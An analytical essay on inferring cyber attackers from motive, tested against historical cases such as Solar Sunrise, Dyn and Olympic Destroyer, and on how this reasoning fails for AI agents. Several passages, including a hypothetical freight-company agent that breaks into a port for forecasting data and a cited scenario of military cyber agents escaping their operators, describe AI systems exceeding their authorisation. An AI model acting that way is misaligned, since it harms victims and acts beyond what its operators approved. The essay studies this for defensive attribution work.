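# Inferring Attackers from Motive When the Attacker Is an AI System

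## What is attribution, and where does motive come into it?

In computer security, attribution is the process of deciding who is responsible for an attack and how confident to be in the answer. *Attributing Cyber Attacks* (Rid and Buchanan, 2014) points out that almost any legal, diplomatic or military response requires someone to identify the offender first. Part of the work is technical, such as reading logs, taking malicious programs apart and tracing servers. Investigators also ask who had a reason to attack, as in ordinary detective work. Motive-based attribution means inferring the culprit from who benefits, whom the attacker targeted and what was going on politically at the time, rather than from technical traces.

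Analysts developed this reasoning for attackers who are people or organisations of people. It is unclear whether it still works when the attacker is an AI system that nobody told to attack. The answer depends partly on where motive enters the analysis.

In an invented case, a company that runs the container port of a small coastal country discovers that an intruder has copied eleven months of cargo manifests. The logs show a login with a clerk's stolen password, from a rented server abroad. On one of the port's machines, the intruder left a small program that looks for files containing the words "manifest" and "defence". Nearly all the commands arrived on weekdays, within the same nine hours. A ship insurer had reported the same server two months earlier, after a break-in of its own.

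The port's analyst can tell from these traces alone how the intruder got in, what left the network and roughly what the program was looking for. She can also guess that the same intruder broke into the insurer. She cannot tell who it was, because the hosting company rents to anyone and the nine-hour day fits several countries. The nine-hour day could also be a false flag, meaning evidence that an attacker plants to make the attack look like someone else's work.

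Then she considers the political context. Her country is in a dispute with a neighbour over arms shipments, the manifests would show which ships carried weapons, and talks between the two governments open next month. The neighbour's office hours also match. She concludes in her report that the neighbour's intelligence service was probably responsible. Apart from the office hours, her only evidence linking the rented server to that state is motive.

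### Machine, operator, sponsor

Lin's *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents* distinguishes between attributing an incident to a machine, to the human being who pressed the keys, and to the party ultimately responsible. At the port, these are the rented server, an unidentified person or team, and (if the analyst is right) the neighbour's government. The journal version, also called *Attribution of Malicious Cyber Incidents*, adds that the decision-maker's goals determine which of these matters. The port's administrators can block a server without caring who rented it. A prosecutor needs a person, and a foreign ministry usually needs a state.

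Getting from one level to the next is hard. The machine that a victim sees often isn't the attacker's own. *The Diamond Model of Intrusion Analysis* (Caltagirone, Pendergast and Betz, 2013) distinguishes infrastructure that the attacker owns or fully controls from infrastructure controlled by an intermediary, who may not know it is being used. It notes that victims typically mistake the intermediary for the attacker. Investigators who find the right computer still have to prove who was using it and on whose orders, which *Deterring Cyber Coercion* (Blagden, 2020) calls the greater challenge. A sponsor may also have made this harder on purpose. *Honing Cyber Attribution* deals with states that delegate operations to non-state agents, which can hide the state's role.

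Caltagirone and colleagues call the two upper levels the adversary operator, who is the hacker conducting the intrusion, and the adversary customer, which is the entity that "stands to benefit" from it. One person can be both. Lin defines the top level by responsibility, whereas Caltagirone and colleagues define it by benefit. The difference rarely matters with a human sponsor, because the intelligence service that orders a theft also receives the files.

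Investigators can identify an attack's sponsor from evidence other than motive. Rid and Buchanan describe how a researcher at the security firm CrowdStrike used registration data to connect the online handle "cpyy" to a named man. Pictures in the "office" folder of the man's online photo album led to a Shanghai building that housed a unit of the Chinese military, so the researcher could make the connection without asking what China wanted. In the case of Moonlight Maze, a series of intrusions into American government networks that came to light in 1998, investigators combined forensic data with intercepted communications, human sources and past overhead images of suspect buildings. They attributed the intrusions to the Russian government with what Rid and Buchanan call a reasonable level of certainty.

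Evidence of this quality depends on an attacker's mistakes or on an intelligence agency's resources. Rid and Buchanan argue that only states can gather enough of it to attribute the most sophisticated operations with high certainty. The port's analyst, like most defenders, has neither to work with. Motive matters most when such evidence is missing.

### Where motive sits in the published frameworks

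Rid and Buchanan describe attribution with the Q Model, in which Q stands mainly for "questions". The model has a technical layer, which covers how the attack happened, an operational layer, which covers what the attack was (its overall architecture and the attacker's profile), and a strategic layer, which covers who did it and why. From the technical layer to the strategic, the questions become fewer and broader, and the answers less certain. Analysts can answer "What was the intrusion mechanism?" from forensic evidence, but to answer "What was the motive?" they have to develop and test hypotheses. Rid and Buchanan make an exception for some crimes, because a wish for money is easier to identify than a political aim.

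On paper, then, motive belongs to the strategic layer. In practice Rid and Buchanan bring it in much earlier:

- On the technical layer, it enters through targeting. Stolen credit card data suggest organised criminals, product designs suggest competitors in countries that engage in economic espionage, and political or military plans suggest an intelligence agency. Search terms in the code can help too. One operation that came to light in 2014 contained the terms "NATO" and "EU Energy Dialogue".
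- On the operational layer, it enters through the geopolitical context, which can shorten the list of suspects considerably, especially when the attack is highly targeted and nobody has claimed it.
- On the strategic layer, it enters through the damage. A saboteur generally tries to maximise direct costs, while a spy tries to avoid them so as to stay unnoticed and keep collecting.

Rid and Buchanan accept that the geopolitical situation, or intuition, also sometimes alerts officials to an intrusion before any technical indicator does. An analyst who starts there already has a suspect in mind when she opens the logs. They illustrate the danger with a hypothetical about the 2012 attack on the oil company Saudi Aramco. If the Saudi government had found that a few Saudi Shia activists carried it out, investigators prejudiced against Shia activists might have assumed that Iran had tasked the group,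 even if the evidence did not fully support that. Rid and Buchanan recommend developing competing hypotheses and having senior people probe them, if necessary with a separate team that repeats the whole analysis. This should catch a badly supported hypothesis, but it is less clear that it would produce one that nobody on either team had thought of.

The Diamond Model is more formal. Caltagirone and colleagues treat an intrusion as a series of events, and in each event an adversary uses a capability (a tool or technique) over some infrastructure against a victim. They write an event as a list of features, each paired with a confidence value:

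E = ⟨⟨Adversary, c₁⟩, ⟨Capability, c₂⟩, ⟨Infrastructure, c₃⟩, ⟨Victim, c₄⟩, …⟩

The remaining fields record details such as the attack's time, phase and result. Analysts expect to leave many fields empty at first, and the adversary field is the one they most often cannot fill.

The four core features are the corners of a graph, and the lines between them show how an analyst can move from one to another. In the standard example, a victim finds malware, the malware contains a domain name, the domain leads to a server, and the server's registration details point to the adversary. In the basic graph, a line joins every pair of features except adversary and victim, so an analyst who starts from the victim can reach the adversary only through a tool or a piece of infrastructure.

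The extended version of the model fills this gap with a "social-political" feature, which covers motive. Caltagirone and colleagues state as an axiom that a relationship always exists between an adversary and its victims, "even if distant, fleeting, or indirect". They describe it as a relationship between producer and consumer, in which the victim unwittingly supplies a product, such as trade secrets, publicity or computing power, and the adversary consumes it to meet some need. The model lists intent as a sub-entry of this feature rather than as a main feature.

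The analyst at the port followed this line. She reasoned from the victim to the neighbour through what the victim had and the neighbour wanted, and made little use of the server or the program. This shortcut is powerful, but it rests on an axiom that Caltagirone and colleagues assume and do not offer a test of. They write that the social-political approach does not lead directly to new evidence by itself, but can suggest who the adversary or the next victim might be. They also observe that analysts quite commonly match intrusions to political events, and repeat the warning that correlation is not causation.

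The Diamond Model describes attackers' needs very generally. It counts computing resources and bandwidth as a product, and an attacker doesn't need a nationality to consume them. Its list of who might have these needs is narrower: individuals, partnerships, loose collectives, hierarchical groups, non-state actors and states. An AI system that took over servers because it needed computing power would fit the relationship that Caltagirone and colleagues describe, but it would not obviously fit the list.

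The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees the US intelligence agencies, takes a simpler approach in its 2018 document *A Guide to Cyber Attribution*. Its list of indicators includes intent, alongside tradecraft (an attacker's habitual tools and ways of working), infrastructure and malware. The ODNI therefore uses intent to help identify the culprit, whereas Rid and Buchanan, in the Q Model, treat motive mostly as something analysts have to establish.

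Both uses are reasonable, but combining them carelessly makes the argument circular. The port's analyst concluded that the intruder wanted to know about weapons partly because she already had the neighbour in mind. If she then counts an interest in weapons as evidence against the neighbour, she has used her suspicion to support itself. The program's search for "defence" is independent evidence of a sort, but it shows only what the program looked for, not why.

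A judgement about what the attacker is after can also affect how much other evidence counts. The security firm TrendAI assigns default scores to types of evidence so that different analysts start from the same point. According to its *Threat Attribution Framework*, one of the four criteria behind the scores is whether the behaviour reflects long-term intent.

### Cui bono, victimology and geopolitical context

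What analysts call motive covers at least three inferences, and they can fail separately.

An analyst who asks *cui bono*, Latin for "who benefits?", looks for whoever gained from an attack and assumes that the attacker foresaw and wanted the outcome. That assumption is sometimes doubtful because, as Rid and Buchanan note, attackers often do not know the layout of the network they have entered and may cause damage by accident. A cyber attack that leads to a minor power cut could be a warning shot, a failed attempt at something much larger, or a side effect of someone looking around. Asking who gained from the power cut will help identify the attacker only if it was a warning shot.

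Victimology infers an attacker's identity or interests from whom it chose to attack. It does not need an outcome, and it works better with more victims. Little can be inferred from an attack on a port alone, but attacks on a port and a ship insurer suggest an interest in shipping. Caltagirone and colleagues suggest asking, for example, whether the victims share a trait and who would need to attack this particular set. They cite the Russian security firm Kaspersky's analysis of an espionage campaign called Red October, which described victims as embassies, government bodies, military organisations or energy companies, presumably so that readers could infer who might be interested in them. The method works much less well for what they call victims of opportunity, whom the attacker picked because they were vulnerable and available at the right time.

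Analysts use geopolitical context, meaning timing and relations between states, when an attack coincides with a war, an election or a negotiation. Rid and Buchanan mention the attacks that flooded Estonian websites with traffic in 2007 and similar attacks during the 2008 war in Georgia, where the context looks obvious in hindsight. They add that such clear cases are probably exceptions. More often the analyst needs specific regional and historical knowledge, which technical staff tend not to have. The inference can only identify actors with some stake in the politics.

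At the port, all three point to the neighbour, but they all rest on the same dispute over arms shipments. The dispute is why the neighbour would benefit, why a port would be an interesting target and why the timing seems significant. If the dispute turned out to have nothing to do with the theft, none of the three would point to the neighbour any longer, so an analyst who counts them as three separate pieces of evidence will be too confident. If a third victim then came forward, and it was an online retailer of garden furniture, victimology would give much weaker support for blaming the neighbour, although the geopolitical context would not have changed.

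Blagden makes one of the more ambitious cases for reasoning from interests. He builds on earlier research which found that the political interests behind an attack often make the attacker's identity clear even when nobody can trace the attack technically. He calls this strategic attribution, as opposed to tactical or technical attribution. The usual objection is that many actors may share the same interests. Blagden replies that this need not matter for deterrence. A coercer inflicts harm to change someone's behaviour, so it has to reveal what change it wants, and the victim can threaten that interest without knowing exactly who holds it. In his example, Russia could retaliate against interests that all NATO members share without knowing which of them had attacked it.

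The argument is sound for coercion, and Blagden acknowledges its drawbacks, including that retaliation could hit innocent states. But it works only if someone wants the victim to change its behaviour. Blagden defines coercion broadly, so espionage counts if someone later uses the information coercively. Even under that definition, an intrusion with no coercive purpose reveals no political interest to threaten. Analysts may wrongly infer one anyway, as they have sometimes done with human attackers.

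### How the field sorts its suspects

Before an analyst can ask which suspect had a motive, she needs suspects. Lohn (2025), in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, uses six classes of attacker, taken from the Canadian government and also in use at IBM. Most of the descriptions are largely descriptions of motive:

| Class | What mainly distinguishes it, in Lohn's description |
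|---|---|
| Nation-states | Advanced capabilities and large teams; objectives vary |
| Cybercriminals | Usually financial gain |
| Cyberterrorists | Disruption or destruction |
| Hacktivists | A political or social ideology |
| Thrill seekers | Curiosity or entertainment |
| Insiders | Access; some are disgruntled, some recruited, some merely make errors |

None of the classes is for an AI system acting without orders, although Lohn's subject is the effect of AI on cyber conflict. The nearest matches are probably thrill seekers and insiders, at the bottom of the table. Lohn's thrill seekers include hackers who accidentally cause damage while probing other people's systems, and the insiders include well-intentioned people who make damaging mistakes. Investigators of a serious breach are unlikely to start with either class if a hostile state is also a plausible suspect.

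Security firms build similar categories into the names they give hacking groups. CrowdStrike uses animals: Panda for China, Bear for Russia, Kitten for Iran, Spider for criminals and Jackal for hacktivists. It called the group in the Shanghai building Putter Panda. Microsoft has used weather since 2023, with Typhoon for China, Blizzard for Russia and Tempest for groups that hack for money. Mandiant labels many state-backed groups APT, for "advanced persistent threat", and financially motivated ones FIN. Before giving a group its permanent name, an analyst generally has to decide which country it works for or what it is after.

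The firms do have labels for groups they have not yet placed. Microsoft uses "Storm" with a number, and Mandiant uses UNC, for "uncategorised". An analyst can therefore track an intruder for months by its malware, servers and logs without naming a sponsor. *Conceptualizing a Continuum of Cyber Threat Attribution*, from the security firm DomainTools, calls this "behavioral" attribution. None of the three naming schemes originally had a category for AI systems, though a firm may have added one since. Under the original schemes, an AI system acting without orders would have had to stay under a temporary label or go into a category meant for people.

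### What counts as a non-human attacker

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools, such as a browser or a command line, so that it can take many steps without a person approving each one. A non-human attacker is an AI system that carries out an attack no person ordered. An AI system that attacks on a person's orders doesn't count, however much of the work it does.

Suppose an officer in the neighbour's intelligence service tells an AI agent to get the port's manifests, and the agent finds the password, writes the search program and copies the files with no further help. The attacker is human and the agent is a tool. The officer chose the target for the neighbour's reasons, so the analyst's reasoning from motive works as well as it does when people carry out the whole attack.

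Now suppose that a freight company asks an AI agent to predict delays at the port. The agent lacks the data it needs, so it breaks in and takes them. It searches for "defence" because military cargo gets priority at the docks and delays everything else. It works on weekdays because that is when the company runs its forecasts. Nobody at the company ordered a break-in or would have approved one. The attacker is now an AI, yet the logs could look the same as before. AI agents did break into real organisations in 2026.

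Some cases are mixed. A criminal might send an agent to rob the insurer, and the agent might then attack the port without instructions. The insurer's attacker is then human and the port's is not, even though the same software attacked both from the same server. Instructions can also be vague. If a manager tells an agent to get the data "whatever it takes", reasonable people will disagree about whether the manager ordered a break-in.

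Lin's three levels still apply to the freight company's agent, though imperfectly. The machine is the rented server, as before. The operator is the agent, which the journal version of Lin's paper allows for by describing the perpetrator as "often" a human being. The top level is the party that someone can hold ultimately responsible. Lin's definition doesn't require that party to have given an order, and nobody did here. It could be the developer, meaning the company or group that built or ran the AI system, whether or not it intended the act.

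The Diamond Model's customer is harder to identify. The freight company gains a slightly better forecast. If another firm built the agent, that firm gains nothing from the theft and may lose a great deal once it becomes public. The neighbour, which had no part in the theft, would have profited far more from the manifests than either firm.

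## How reliable has motive been as a guide to human attackers?

Reasoning from motive has also misled investigators about human attackers, so its failure with an AI system is notable only if it usually works with people. The public record is mixed. In several well-known cases, people suspected a foreign state because the political situation seemed to fit, but the culprits turned out to be teenagers or fraudsters. In another case, investigators could see no motive and set aside the possibility of an attack. But in 2018, doubts about motive helped analysts notice that someone had forged evidence implicating North Korea.

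### Iraq and Solar Sunrise

In February 1998, intruders got into unclassified computers belonging to the US Department of Defense, in a case that investigators called Solar Sunrise. Iraq had barred United Nations weapons inspectors from certain sites, and the United States was sending about 2,000 Marines and a third aircraft carrier to the Persian Gulf. According to the National Security Archive (2023), the FBI knew of at least eleven compromised systems by late that month. The intruders had reached logistics, administration and accounting systems, which the military needed to deploy its forces. They had also passed through Emirnet, an internet provider in the United Arab Emirates and one of very few internet gateways into Iraq.

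Iraq looked like a good suspect on all the grounds the port's analyst used. It would benefit if the deployment were delayed, the main victims were military, and the timing matched. An FBI memo from the period records that the "scale and timing" of the intrusions had raised major concerns at the Department of Defense. John Hamre, the deputy defence secretary, called the intrusions the most organised and systematic attack the Pentagon had seen.

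The intruders were two 16-year-olds in Cloverdale, California, and Ehud Tenenbaum, an older teenager in Israel who guided them. Investigators found them by tracing their connections. According to The Irish Times' *Cyber attack reveals need for more security*, investigators sought nine court orders to follow the trail through servers in several countries, while steering the intruders towards systems that were already compromised and letting them download worthless files. According to an FBI memo published by the National Security Archive, agents then intercepted data under a court order, used it to help obtain a search warrant, and searched the two Californians' homes on 25 February. Both boys confessed and gave information about the Israeli.

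It is less clear how firmly officials had believed Iraq was responsible. The Register reported that Hamre and others became convinced they were watching Iraqi information warfare. But in *Hamre Acts to Hamper Hackers*, a Pentagon news item on DVIDS, Hamre recalled that after about a week officials thought the intruders were "probably hackers" but could not be sure because of the overseas element. He said this after the arrests, when it was easier to say that officials had suspected hackers all along. However, the FBI memo also records a worry rather than a conclusion. Motive probably gave officials a leading suspect and alarmed them, but did not lead them to rule out hackers.

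The server in the Emirates was weaker evidence for the Iraqi theory than it seemed, because it was not fully independent of the political context. The intruders had also used servers in Germany, France, Israel and Taiwan, and the United States was not preparing to fight any of those countries. Emirnet stood out because of the crisis, so an official who treated it as separate evidence was partly counting the crisis twice. Other details fitted amateurs at least as well. The intruders exploited a weakness that administrators had been told to fix the previous December, and they also broke into systems at Harvard and Notre Dame, which had little to do with the deployment of Marines. A state can use a well-known weakness too, so none of this ruled Iraq out.

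### A bank breach and an internet outage

JPMorgan Chase disclosed in 2014 that intruders had taken data on more than 83 million accounts. The United States had recently imposed sanctions on Russia over Ukraine, and press reports raised the possibility that Russia was retaliating. An American bank would be a reasonable target for retaliation against financial sanctions.

In July 2015 the authorities made arrests over a stock fraud that reporters linked to the breach. The accused allegedly used bulk emails and pre-planned trading to push up the prices of at least five stocks for their own profit (Fortune, 2015). That November, federal prosecutors charged Gery Shalon, an Israeli, with orchestrating the hacking. The US Department of Justice's *Attorney General and Manhattan U.S. Attorney Announce Charges* describes intrusions that served stock manipulation as well as large gambling and payment-processing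 schemes. The Manhattan US attorney called the case "securities fraud on cyber steroids", according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Three charged in massive hack scheme against JP Morgan Chase, others*. eWEEK put the group's takings at $100 million or more and noted that the indictment followed a year of speculation about who was responsible.

One of the accused, the American Joshua Aaron, had lived in Russia, and Fortune (2016) reported that he was returning from there to face the charges. But living in Russia does not show that he worked for its government, and the charges describe a business run for profit.

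In this case, two kinds of reasoning from motive led to different suspects. The geopolitical context suggested Russia. The choice of target suggested criminals, because a fraudster who promotes stocks by email has an obvious use for a list of bank customers. Rid and Buchanan apply the same logic to stolen card numbers. The press reported only that officials were considering a suspect, which is much weaker than an attribution, so the case is better evidence of how quickly people connect a breach to a diplomatic quarrel than of a mistake by investigators.

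The attack on Dyn is a similar case. Dyn, a New Hampshire company, helped computers find websites by translating their names into network addresses. On 21 October 2016, a flood of traffic overwhelmed it, and users had trouble reaching sites including Twitter, Amazon, PayPal and Netflix. The traffic came from a botnet, a large number of hijacked devices under one group's control, including internet-connected cameras and video recorders. The American presidential election was less than three weeks away, and some observers suspected a state, though that suspicion seems not to have gone beyond commentary.

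About four years later, someone who had been a minor at the time pleaded guilty. According to the US Department of Justice, the group had been trying to knock Sony's PlayStation Network offline for a sustained period, and Dyn suffered as a result. The aim described in the court documents was only to take down a gaming service, although the case is sometimes retold as a quarrel among gamers.

Asking who would gain from cutting off Twitter and PayPal therefore meant asking about a side effect. Rid and Buchanan had warned of this kind of mistake with their example of an accidental power cut. Dark Reading's *Juvenile Pleads Guilty to 2016 DNS Attack* reports that most of the botnet's other targets were online gamers or gaming platforms. An analyst with the full list of victims would have had good reason to look for a suspect interested in games, even though nothing about the victim that mattered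 most to the public pointed to games.

### Poisonings without a visible motive

Investigators can also make the opposite mistake and rule out an attack because they cannot think of anyone who would want it. The best-documented example is a salmonella outbreak in and around The Dalles, a small town in Oregon, where 751 people fell ill in September and October 1984. *A Large Community Outbreak of Salmonellosis Caused by Intentional Contamination* (Török, Tauxe and colleagues, JAMA, 1997) describes how health investigators linked most cases to ten restaurants and identified their salad bars as the main source of infection. The foods involved differed between restaurants, and investigators found no ingredient, supplier or water source that all ten shared.

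Deliberate contamination would have explained this. The investigators considered it early but set it aside because they could see no motive, nobody had claimed responsibility, and they knew of no earlier incident like it. These reasons were sensible, since most outbreaks of food poisoning are accidents and investigators often fail to find the source of an accidental one.

About a year later, a criminal investigation found that members of a nearby religious commune had put the bacteria in the salad bars. Investigators found a strain in the commune's laboratory that they could not distinguish from the one in the outbreak. The members had wanted to influence a local election by making other voters too ill to take part. This motive was fairly specific, but only someone already thinking about the commune would have seen it.

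The missing motive was therefore much weaker evidence than it seemed, because it meant only that none of the people the investigators had thought of had a reason to do it. Similarly, if the port's country had been on good terms with everyone, the analyst might have dismissed the copied manifests as the work of a bored amateur and closed the file.

The health investigators had other reasons for their judgement, and it's impossible to say how much the missing motive contributed. Still, this case shows the reasoning more clearly than the computer cases do, because Török and colleagues explained why the investigators had rejected the right answer.

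### The forged fingerprint at the Winter Olympics

On 9 February 2018, shortly before the opening ceremony of the Winter Olympics in Pyeongchang, South Korea, malware disabled computers that the Games depended on. Display monitors and Wi-Fi failed, and visitors could not print tickets from the website. At one ski resort, lifts and gates stopped working. The malware, which researchers named Olympic Destroyer, stole passwords, used them to spread to other machines, and wiped files on shared drives. SecurityWeek noted that there was no apparent attempt at extortion, which made a political motive more likely than a financial one.

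The technical evidence supported too many suspects:

- **China.** The security firm Intezer found that 18.5 per cent of the code also appeared in a tool used by APT3, a Chinese group. But as Cisco Talos, another team of security researchers, observed, that tool was based on Mimikatz, a program that anyone can download. Intezer also found a function for generating encryption keys that it had previously seen only in the malware of APT10, another Chinese group.
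- **North Korea.** The malware checked for a file whose name resembled those used in an earlier bank theft by Lazarus, a North Korean group. It also wiped only the first few kilobytes of large files, as a Lazarus program did. Both details were already public, so anyone could have copied them.
- **Russia.** The malware spread in some of the same ways as NotPetya, which had caused damage around the world in 2017. Here too, much of the resemblance came from publicly available tools.

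Technical traces can mislead as badly as motive can. According to Kaspersky, research teams had between them attributed the malware to all three countries within days, based on features like these.

Kaspersky's researchers then found what looked like conclusive evidence of Lazarus's involvement. Some executable files contain a "Rich header", which records details of the software used to build them and can serve as a fingerprint of the author's working environment. Kaspersky's *OlympicDestroyer is here to trick the industry* reports that the header in the file-wiping component exactly matched known Lazarus malware and matched nothing else in the company's collection.

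Some of the researchers still doubted that Lazarus was responsible. Kaspersky saw no rational motive for Lazarus, and Kim Jong-un's sister was at the opening ceremony. The tradecraft didn't match Lazarus's either. Lazarus had protected its programs with passwords of at least thirty characters and never stored them inside the malware, whereas these attackers had used "123" and written it into the code. So the researchers compared the header with the program by hand and found that its details did not match the code, which meant that someone had forged the header. They also found another copy of the wiper with its original header.

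This is the best evidence that motive can protect analysts against a false flag. An attacker can copy a file name or a header, but it is much harder to give North Korea a reason to sabotage an event that its leader's sister is attending. When the motive and the traces disagree, the analyst has a reason to check the traces again. Kaspersky's researchers did so, and a technical test, not North Korea's lack of motive, led them to reject the header. The mismatch in tradecraft also made them suspicious, so they might have caught the forgery without considering motive.

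Finding the real culprit was harder. In February 2018, anonymous American intelligence officials blamed Russian military spies. The South China Morning Post's *Russia ‘hacked the Olympics’* reported this claim and analysts' suggestion that Russia was retaliating against the International Olympic Committee. The committee had barred Russian athletes from competing under their own flag in December 2017, after a long investigation into state-sponsored doping. Kaspersky noticed that the attackers had used services favoured by a Russian-speaking group called Sofacy, but thought that somebody might be framing Sofacy. Its list of possible motives included a signal in secret negotiations, a test of the worm, and an experiment in deceiving researchers, but not retaliation for the doping ban.

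In October 2020, American prosecutors charged six officers of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. The US Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2020) alleges that the officers imitated Lazarus's malware as part of a false flag, and that the campaign against the Games was a response to the ban. It names the officers who wrote parts of the malware and gives the dates on which one of them composed particular emails. Nobody could have inferred these details from Russia's grievance. No trial has tested the allegations, but the indictment is much stronger evidence than the anonymous briefings of 2018.

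The motive in the indictment does not fit the dates perfectly. Prosecutors say the officers began preparing to target the committee in early November 2017, about a month before the ban. Kaspersky found that on 10 October somebody had bought a server later used in the attack. The broader grievance was older, since a commission had confirmed widespread Russian doping in 2015 and 111 Russian athletes had missed the 2016 Summer Games. The officers may have expected the ban, or begun by spying and turned to sabotage once it came. The political context therefore suggested the right country, but the ban, which everyone cited as the motive, cannot have prompted the preparations.

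Motive was also less useful for choosing between groups within Russia. The accused officers belonged to Unit 74455, which researchers call Sandworm. Sofacy, which CrowdStrike calls Fancy Bear, is a different group. Both could be expected to share Russia's grievance, so a company that relied on motive could not have told them apart.

### Attackers can fake a motive too

Motive helps analysts spot a false flag only if the forger frames someone with no apparent reason to attack. North Korea was a plausible scapegoat for an attack on South Korea, since the two countries have never signed a peace treaty. If relations between them had been worse that February, and no member of the Kim family had attended the Olympics, North Korea's motive would have seemed to confirm the forged header. An attacker who understands how analysts work will try to frame someone with an obvious motive.

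Attackers can also misrepresent what they want. The US Department of Justice accuses the same GRU unit of creating NotPetya, malware that looked like ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. It demanded $300 in bitcoin, but the attackers could not have restored the files even if victims paid. An analyst who trusted the ransom note would have looked for criminals seeking money rather than a government.

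The rest of the context supported a different conclusion. The attackers had distributed NotPetya through Ukrainian accounting software on the eve of Ukraine's Constitution Day. They could easily write a false ransom note, but to hide their interest in Ukraine they would have had to attack somewhere else, or attack so many other countries that Ukraine no longer stood out. The choice of victims is therefore harder to fake than a message, at least when the attacker has chosen them for a reason.

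One person can also have more than one motive. Prosecutors say that Anatoliy Kovalev, one of the six officers, also targeted Russian property companies, car dealers and cryptocurrency businesses, apparently for personal profit. An analyst who connected all of his victims and assumed a single motive would have struggled to explain why Russian military intelligence was attacking Russian businesses.

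### The pattern, and the cases nobody hears about

Motive was most useful at the Olympics, where analysts already had the right country on their list and needed a reason to prefer it to two others. It did the most harm in The Dalles, where investigators had dismissed the idea of a deliberate attacker and the absence of a motive helped keep them from reconsidering. These cases support the view that motive helps people choose among suspects they are already considering but misleads them when they have discounted the right kind of suspect.

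In the other cases, the politics made a state look more likely to be the attacker than it should have, but nobody forgot that there were other suspects. According to Hamre, from the second week of Solar Sunrise officials thought ordinary hackers were the most likely culprits. Any bank would expect criminals to be among its attackers.

None of the five cases involved a kind of culprit that nobody had thought possible. Teenagers, fraudsters, religious extremists and intelligence officers were all familiar types, even if investigators underrated some of them. An investigator who has underrated a suspect can correct the mistake when new evidence arrives.

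Where the public record shows how investigators identified the culprit, they relied mostly on evidence other than motive, such as intercepted data, a bacterial strain or a confession. Investigators corrected the wrong guess within weeks in Solar Sunrise, where the intruders were still active and could be followed. The correction took about a year in The Dalles and around four years for Dyn. A wrong guess from motive may therefore go uncorrected for a long time, and a government that has to respond in the first week may have little other evidence.

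Five cases cannot give an error rate. Estimating one would require a large set of incidents in which the culprit is known from independent evidence, along with what analysts originally concluded and why, including conclusions they never published. Famous cases are a poor substitute because people remember them for their surprising endings, while a guess that later evidence confirms rarely makes the news.

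The mistakes that become public also tend to be cases where a suspected state turned out to be a private individual. The public often learns the truth from an arrest, and police can arrest a teenager in California much more easily than an intelligence officer in a hostile country. If analysts blamed one state for the work of another, or blamed criminals for the work of a state, the error could go unnoticed indefinitely.

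Organisations with intercepted communications or human sources are best placed to expose such errors, but Cisco Talos points out that they may be the least likely to share what they know, because doing so could reveal how they collect it. Even they may miss some errors. Without the criminal investigation, the outbreak in The Dalles would probably have remained an unexplained case of food poisoning, and nobody would have counted it as a failure of attribution.

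## Which assumptions about attackers does an AI system break?

The culprits in all these cases were human, so analysts who suspected the wrong country were still right about some things. The teenagers in Solar Sunrise lived somewhere, had chosen their targets for their own reasons, and could confess. An AI agent that breaks in without orders shares only some of these traits.

The port's analyst relies on at least eight assumptions about attackers. The freight company's agent, which took the port's manifests to improve a forecast, breaks some of them much more badly than others.

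### Mirror-imaging

Analysts rarely write these assumptions down, probably because the assumptions have been true of everyone they have investigated. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) describes mirror-imaging, in which an analyst who does not know how the other side thinks assumes it will act as her own side would. Heuer based the book on articles he wrote for CIA analysts between 1978 and 1986, so he had foreign governments in mind.

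In 1977, American intelligence agencies had evidence of what looked like a nuclear test site in South Africa. According to Heuer, many analysts, especially those who knew least about the country, tended to dismiss it because they thought South Africa had no enemy against which a nuclear weapon would be useful. South Africa did build nuclear weapons. The analysts had discounted physical evidence because they judged South Africa's interests from an American point of view.

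Heuer recommends finding out how the other government sees its own interests, which analysts can do by studying its speeches, recruiting sources or asking a specialist. It is less clear what they would study for an AI agent, which may have no interests that concern the victim. If the port's analyst asks herself what she would want with the manifests, she may guess the wrong purpose, or assume a purpose concerning the port when the intruder had none. Heuer accepts that mirror-imaging is sometimes the only option, but warns analysts not to put much confidence in it.

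AI agents are also easy to mistake for human attackers. Developers train the underlying models on human writing, so an agent's commands and notes tend to look like a person's.

Another common error Heuer describes is to explain someone's behaviour by their character and give too little weight to their circumstances. This error could be particularly serious with an AI agent. The freight company's agent had a task, lacked some data and found a password that worked, and these circumstances explain almost everything it did. An analyst who starts by asking what kind of attacker steals military cargo records will probably conclude that the attacker was a spy.

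### A country, an employer and someone who gains

People who break into computers live somewhere, and the organised ones usually work for somebody, so it makes sense to ask whose side they are on. An AI agent has no nationality, but investigators can easily find countries to associate with it. Suppose the freight company is Dutch, the firm that built the model is American and the rented server is in Singapore. An investigator could truthfully connect the break-in to all three countries, but she would be wrong to infer state sponsorship, because none of their governments had anything to do with it.

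The assumption that the attacker has an employer holds up better. The agent was working for the freight company, so searching for its employer could lead investigators to the right organisation. They would still be wrong to conclude that the company wanted the manifests stolen.

Human attackers usually expect to get something out of an attack, if only entertainment, so investigators look for whoever gained. At the port, this leads them to suspect the neighbour, although the agent took the records only for its forecast. According to Heuer, this mistake is tempting because people infer goals from effects, and the effects they know best are the ones on themselves. The port's analyst knows that the port lost information about weapons, so the analyst looks for someone who wanted that information.

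### Victims and timing

A human team can attack only a few targets at a time, so its choices are some evidence of its interests. An agent's choices mostly reflect its task and which systems it could get into. If the freight company's agent had also broken into the ship insurer, an analyst using victimology would have correctly inferred an interest in shipping. The analyst's only mistake would be to assume that the interest was hostile or political. Victimology would fail completely if an agent took over a hospital's server because it needed somewhere to run a calculation.

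The choice of victim might be more revealing if a state had built the system for war. Dubber and Lazar (2025), in *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure*, argue that states will design such agents to attack electricity, fuel and water supplies, because threatening these gives a state leverage over its rivals. If one of these agents escaped its operators' control, its victims would probably still reflect its design. An analyst could reasonably infer that a military had built it, but not that any government had ordered the attack. Their argument is a prediction, and as of 2025 they knew of no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous military cyber agent.

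Analysts can learn about people from timing because governments act when it is useful to them and employees work during the day. *How AI agents could make threat attribution harder*, a blog post by the security services company Conscia, lists working hours among the clues that analysts combine. The nine-hour day at the port was a clue to the freight company's schedule, and an agent that ran around the clock would not have left even that clue.

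When an attack coincides with political events, the timing is weaker evidence than it seems, even if the attacker is human. Heuer describes an experiment in which nurses looked at 100 cards, each representing a patient, and judged whether a certain symptom was related to a certain disease. About 25 cards showed both the symptom and the disease. Eighteen of the 19 nurses who saw this set thought there was at least a weak relationship, but there was none. To see this, they would also have had to count the cards with only the symptom, only the disease, or neither.

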